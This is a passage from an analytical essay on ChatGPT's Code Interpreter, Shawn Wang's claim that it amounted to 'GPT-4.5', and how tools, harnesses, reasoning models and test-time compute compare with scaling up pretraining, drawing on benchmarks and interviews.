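3. Estimate C′, the compute needed to train a model that reaches the higher score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose that scores on a data-analysis test rise by 10 points whenever training compute grows tenfold, and that a code sandbox adds 15 points. The sandbox then raises the score as much as multiplying training compute by 10<sup>15/10</sup>, or about 32. On an essay test where the sandbox adds nothing, the equivalent multiplier is 10<sup>0</sup> = 1. The model that OpenAI eventually named GPT-4.5 took roughly ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. By that measure, the sandbox provides more than a half-version upgrade on the data-analysis test but none on the essay test, so whether it equals a new version depends on the test.

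The result also depends heavily on how fast scores rise with scale. If tenfold compute added only 5 points on the data-analysis test, the same 15-point gain would be worth 10<sup>3</sup>, or 1,000, times the compute, so Wang's "1000x" is not absurd as a figure for one test. Davidson and colleagues calculated a factor of more than 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks. Its developers had fine-tuned the model in that case on carefully cleaned technical text, and it answered by majority vote. But Davidson's team stressed that a large factor on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as that much extra training, which tends to improve a model on many kinds of task.

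Among the real cases studied, the closest to Code Interpreter is Toolformer, a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and a question-answering system. On tests of mathematics, facts and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so tool use was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. On another set of questions, it was equivalent to more than a 7-fold increase. Tool use did not improve translation, even though the model could call on a translator.

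Compute-equivalent gain cannot be calculated for a task that the bare model cannot do at all. Plain GPT-4 could not return an edited video file, and a larger training run would not have changed that, because the model produces only text. Some of Code Interpreter's most striking uses are tasks of this kind, though they still support the product claim.

### Scores that depend on the setup

The software around a model can also make a large difference to its score. Davidson and colleagues give the example of LATS, a harness, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. LATS has the model try different versions of a program, test them and reflect on the ones that fail. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt containing a few worked examples, although training GPT-4 took an estimated ten times as much compute.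 The compute-equivalent gain was therefore above 10, but LATS also used roughly 80 times as much inference-time compute.

For a related reason, Noam Brown, whose remark about poker had inspired the "1000x", has argued against relying on single scores. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, he argued that performance increasingly depends on how much compute a model uses on a question. Longer reasoning, better harnesses and teams of models all raise scores by using more compute. He proposed plotting performance against compute, and wanted AI companies' safety frameworks to account for users who use a great deal of it.

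The grade-school problems from 2023 already illustrate his point, since either Code Interpreter or ordinary GPT-4 can score higher, depending on how many attempts each one gets. With one attempt at each problem, Zhou and colleagues got 92.9 per cent from Code Interpreter. Earlier researchers had got 96.5 per cent from ordinary GPT-4 with a prompting method that used 40 attempts. Code Interpreter reached 97.0 per cent with five attempts, code checks and a weighted vote.

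## What OpenAI released next and how Wang later described tools and agents

OpenAI did not call anything GPT-4.5 in the four months after Wang bet on the name. It first renamed Code Interpreter "Advanced Data Analysis". In November 2023, at its first DevDay, a conference for developers, it launched the Assistants API, a service for building agents. According to E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents, developers could give an assistant two ready-made tools. One retrieved passages from documents, and the other was the Python sandbox, which was again called Code Interpreter.

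Wang could have argued that the bet was void, because he had predicted a name for a model and OpenAI released a tool. During the Twitter Space, Willison had asked for access to the fine-tuned model itself, so that developers could run its code on their own machines. OpenAI instead gave them the sandbox, the half of Code Interpreter that Wang considered easy to copy. Developers could now compare a model's work with and without the sandbox, but they still couldn't test the model that had impressed people in July, so Wang's claim about the model remained as hard to check as before. In Latent Space's *Developers as the distribution layer of AGI*, an account of the 2025 DevDay, Wang later cited the launch of Code Interpreter with approval, as an example of OpenAI's willingness to offer developers what ChatGPT users already had.

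### The model that became GPT-4.5

OpenAI released its own GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) sorted the company's models into two lines. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 had improved mainly through larger pretraining runs, while o1 and o3-mini had learned to reason step by step before answering, which GPT-4.5 did not do. The official version number therefore reflected the size of the pretraining run, which Code Interpreter had not changed. GPT-4.5 also did not fit Wang's own rule that half a version should mean more training for the same model, because it was a new and very large model.

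Karpathy, who had praised Code Interpreter in 2023, tried GPT-4.5 before its release and said it used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, quoted him as saying that "everything is a little bit better", though in ways that were hard to point to. Karpathy also asked the public to choose between answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time. GPT-4o won four of the five rounds, although GPT-4.5 cost developers 30 times as much per input token. OpenAI's testers had preferred GPT-4.5 57 to 63 per cent of the time, depending on the type of question.

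Tenfold pretraining had thus produced a broad, faint improvement, the reverse of the sandbox's narrow but obvious one.

A coding test called SWE-bench Verified gives some idea of how the real GPT-4.5 compared with a system that used tools. In each task, the model is given a software project and a description of a real fault, and must repair the code without seeing the tests used to check the repair. GPT-4.5 solved 38 per cent of the tasks. OpenAI's *Deep research system card* gives a figure of 68 per cent for deep research, an agent from the same month that searches the web and writes reports.

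Tools explain only part of this 30-point lead. Web access contributed nothing, since deep research scored 68 per cent with or without it. Deep research also had reasoning training, which GPT-4.5 lacked. o1 had reasoning training too and scored in between, at about 48 per cent, but OpenAI ran it in a simpler harness that collected up to five proposed repairs. The company ran its newer reasoning models in a harness designed for editing files and debugging in stages. Nobody varied the model, the reasoning and the harness one at a time, so we can't tell how much of the 30 points came from each.

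The lead also depended on the task. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* reports that deep research led by 38 points on a set of tasks in a Linux terminal, such as setting up a server. But both systems scored 79 per cent on coding questions from OpenAI's job interviews, and both won at least a bronze medal in only 11 per cent of a set of machine-learning competitions.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 reached ChatGPT Plus the week after its launch, and subscribers could use it with Code Interpreter. In *Demo of ChatGPT Code Interpreter running in o3-mini-high*, Willison wrote that GPT-4.5 had slightly disappointed him through the API, but that Code Interpreter made its strengths "a whole lot more evident". He had asked it to design a compact notation for describing data and then test the design. This was a single demonstration on a task that suited the tool, but it shows how little the model had in common with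 the tool Wang had called "GPT-4.5", since the tool could be added to the model.

Riley Goodside, whose 2022 prompt had inspired Wang's "Code Core", then noticed that OpenAI had also quietly enabled Code Interpreter for o3-mini. This let a model trained to reason run a program partway through its reasoning and take the result into account. According to Willison, the sandbox had received very few upgrades in two years.

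That had changed by January 2026. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, described a large expansion of the sandbox that he could not find documented. It could now run shell commands and code in several languages besides Python. It could also install missing software packages, which had often caused failures in 2023.

The code environment was still mostly closed to the internet. In research notes from the same day, Willison (2026) reported that ordinary code could not open outside connections. Packages came through OpenAI's own servers, and a separate function fetched files from selected public addresses. In 2023, Wang had wondered why OpenAI blocked the web at all, since engineers already understood sandboxes well.

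By August 2026, ordinary ChatGPT seemed to have lost the ability to install packages, according to news.baeke.info's (2026) summary of Willison's later experiments. But subscribers paying at least $20 a month could use ChatGPT Work, a separate mode whose sandbox had internet access and could copy a whole software project from GitHub.

### Reasoning models and the compute forecast

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, two weeks before that year's DevDay, according to Latent Space's *Building AGI in Real Time* (2024). The model learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training favours the ones that succeed.

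Fourteen months earlier, Wang had called inference-time compute the next frontier. He had also joked in a footnote that OpenAI might have put off training GPT-5 because more pretraining was no longer the point. OpenAI's figures for GPT-4.5 show what each kind of scaling had achieved by early 2025:

| Per cent correct | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
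| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |

A small reasoning model outperformed the largest non-reasoning model on mathematics and software problems. Wang was right about the source of the next big gains on such problems.

Wang was less accurate about how models would improve. The last part of his essay, "The Road to GPT-5: Code Augmented Inference", presented running code as the way forward. But o1 reasoned in text, and its developers improved it by training it to reason better. Reasoning models were later able to run code as a tool.

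OpenAI had also been looking for such a method before Code Interpreter's general release. In Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman recalls a meeting soon after the company trained GPT-4. He and his colleagues asked why a model that could answer almost any question was not yet artificial general intelligence. They decided that it was unreliable and needed to try out ideas and learn from the results. They had about ten approaches in mind, most of which failed.

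In a 2025 interview with Latent Space, Brown recalled becoming convinced around October or November 2023, after Wang's essay, that OpenAI had found the right approach. He said many colleagues had seen the work mainly as a way to learn more from limited data, and there was debate about how much computing power it deserved. One researcher who left for a competitor before o1 came out thought OpenAI was exaggerating the work's importance.

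The loop Brockman described resembles Code Interpreter's, with attempts, results and corrections. Reinforcement learning changes the model, while Code Interpreter's corrections helped only with the conversation in progress. Graveley had suggested in the Space that OpenAI would train on the programs people ran in Code Interpreter. Neither Brockman nor Brown said Code Interpreter contributed to o1, so the resemblance is not evidence that one led to the other.

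### How far the extra thinking goes

In his introduction to the Brown interview, Wang called the 1,000- to 10,000-fold equivalence between thinking time and model size "well understood now". In the interview, Brown gave a range of 1,000 to 100,000, and he was talking about poker, the cooperative card game Hanabi and the negotiation game Diplomacy. He cited these results to explain why the language models of 2021 had seemed limited to him, since they answered at once and showed no such effect. His figures show that more thinking time can match a very large increase in model size, but they don't measure the equivalence for o1 or its successors.

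Brown also said that a model must already be fairly capable before extra thinking helps. He doubted that reasoning training would have helped GPT-2 at all, and compared it to asking a pigeon to think hard about chess. Wang concluded in his notes that OpenAI could not have gone straight from GPT-3 to o1, though he acknowledged that nobody had tested this. If Wang was right, pretraining remained necessary even after it stopped being the main source of new gains.

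Some questions hardly benefit from more thinking time. Brown's example was a person's date of birth, which a model without web access can't work out if it hasn't learned it. The table supports his point, since GPT-4.5 did far better than o3-mini on short factual questions. A search tool would help with these, so tools and thinking time can make up for different weaknesses.

Cost was another limit, since Brown expected models to go from thinking for minutes to thinking for hours, days and weeks, which would be increasingly expensive. He added that they were learning to use the time better. On some questions o3 thought for longer than o1-preview, though not radically longer, and it was much better mainly because its thinking had improved. Some of the improvement that seems to come from inference-time compute therefore comes from training.

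Brown worried more about waiting time. If a model takes three weeks to answer, researchers need at least three weeks to find out whether their latest change worked, and they can run only some of their experiments in parallel. He called this the strongest argument for expecting slow progress. Run times kept growing nonetheless. By September 2025, OpenAI employee Thibault Sottiaux was saying that the coding model GPT-5-Codex had worked for up to seven hours on difficult code restructurings, Latent Space reported.

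In his 2023 essay for Latent Space, Wang had quoted Brown asking how much people would pay for inference to get a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Brown said in the interview that trials might delay drug discovery no matter how well a model reasons, because it takes years to learn whether a treatment prolongs life.

The interview also covered a criticism that applies to Code Interpreter, that reasoning models would do well only where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Brown replied that deep research wrote good reports and was popular, even though nobody can score a research report automatically. Fanelli asked whether readers could tell an excellent report from one that merely looked good, and Brown thought they could. His example shows that reasoning models can be useful for work without a simple test. But popularity is weak evidence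 of accuracy, and readers who know enough to spot the mistakes have less need of the report.

### From Code Interpreter to agents

Wang had turned towards code and agents before Code Interpreter's general release. In June 2023 he published "The Rise of the AI Engineer", about programmers who build products on existing models. In the Code Interpreter essay a few days later, he called the models' ability to write code "a big driver" of that rise. He thought it also mattered to people who cannot program, since they could describe what they wanted and have the model write the code.

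As the Space ended, Wang announced an October conference for AI engineers and said that in all his work he was "pivoting very much towards exploring the intersection of code" and language models. He had already bought the conference's web address, and Code Interpreter's launch gave him a striking example for work he had begun earlier.

Wang made a more specific prediction about "agent clouds", whose sandboxes he expected to start on demand and return error messages a model could use. Several start-ups were already competing, and he disclosed a small investment in one of them. By November 2023, E2B was explaining to customers how its sandboxes differed from the one in the Assistants API. OpenAI later built more of this itself. Brown described giving a task to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and getting finished changes back five minutes later. The products Wang foresaw do exist, but that is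 little evidence of whether renting sandboxes became a large industry of its own or a feature of the AI companies' services.

Willison (2023) linked to *AGI is Being Achieved Incrementally*, the Latent Space episode about the first DevDay, which again featured him and Volkov. The title fits Wang's earlier view that a major advance had arrived without a new version number. According to the episode's introduction, as given in a repost of the transcript, the Code Interpreter discussion had by then reached an audience of 22,000.

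By September 2025 Wang expected more of a coding model. Writing in Latent Space, he defined agentic coding as work in many steps, with tools, on real software projects. He had spent dozens of hours over several months trying to solve a problem in his own code with Claude Code, a coding agent from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. GPT-5 solved it by adding statements to the program that logged what it was doing, having Wang run it and report the logs, and then finding the fault. Wang wrote that the model "thought with tools".

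In 2023, Wang was impressed that a model fixed its code after a crash. He was later impressed that GPT-5 looked for evidence before attempting a repair, which is closer to how a good programmer works. This is only one anecdote, and the months of failed attempts may have helped Wang describe the problem better.

His view of testing had changed too. In 2023 he had wanted someone to run Code Interpreter on BIG-bench or MMLU. Now he pointed out that GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5 scored nearly the same on SWE-bench, 74.5 and 74.9 per cent, even though developers had become much more enthusiastic about OpenAI's coding tools. He attributed this enthusiasm to better training and more ways to use Codex, including an automatic code reviewer. To measure such improvements, he had begun a blind trial in which maintainers of open-source projects rated different models' work on real tasks.

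Wang's account of Codex resembles his 2023 claim that Code Interpreter was both a model and a sandbox. But he did not present the account as a development of the GPT-4.5 argument, nor did he mention that argument when he interviewed Brown. The later work shows that he remained interested in similar questions, but the 2023 essay may not have shaped it.

### Whether stronger models need a harness

Brown disagreed with much of the industry that Wang wrote for. "The ideal harness is no harness," he told Latent Space, calling harnesses a crutch that models would outgrow. He had opposed testing OpenAI's models on Pokémon with software built to help them play. He preferred to let o3 play without it, watch it do badly and then improve the model.

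Brown's best evidence was what happened to the elaborate systems engineers had built before o1, which called GPT-4o many times to imitate reasoning. Reasoning models then did better when given the plain question, and the surrounding software often made them worse. Brown advised developers not to spend six months on something that a new model might replace in six months. Wang objected that everyone gave this advice without explaining how to follow it. Brown's one suggestion was to collect data for fine-tuning, since that would still be useful with a stronger model.

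Brockman made a similar point to Latent Space about OpenAI's gold-medal results in the 2025 international olympiads for mathematics and informatics. He said the harness differed a little between the two contests, but he credited the underlying models for the results.

How far this counts against Wang depends on the meaning of "harness". Brown did not object to tools. He thought a model playing chess should be able to call a program that checks whether a move is legal, as long as the model decides when to use it. But he objected to letting the model take back an illegal move, because many real actions cannot be undone. A robot cannot undo a movement that broke something, but it could have tried the movement in a simulation first. Wang had made almost the same argument for sandboxes in 2023.

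So Brown's argument counts against the software that tells a model what to do next much more than it counts against giving the model a computer. A stronger model can decide when to run a program and what to do if it fails, but it still needs somewhere to run it. OpenAI's products have developed this way, with the models taking over more of the planning while the sandbox gained new languages and, in some versions, an internet connection.

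Even the planning software has lasted longer than the word "crutch" suggests. Latent Space traced Codex back to an internal OpenAI harness called 10X. In his 2026 talk on test-time compute, Brown included better harnesses among the ways to get more out of a model. He had said that harnesses would eventually disappear but gave no date, and the timing matters to developers choosing what to build this year.
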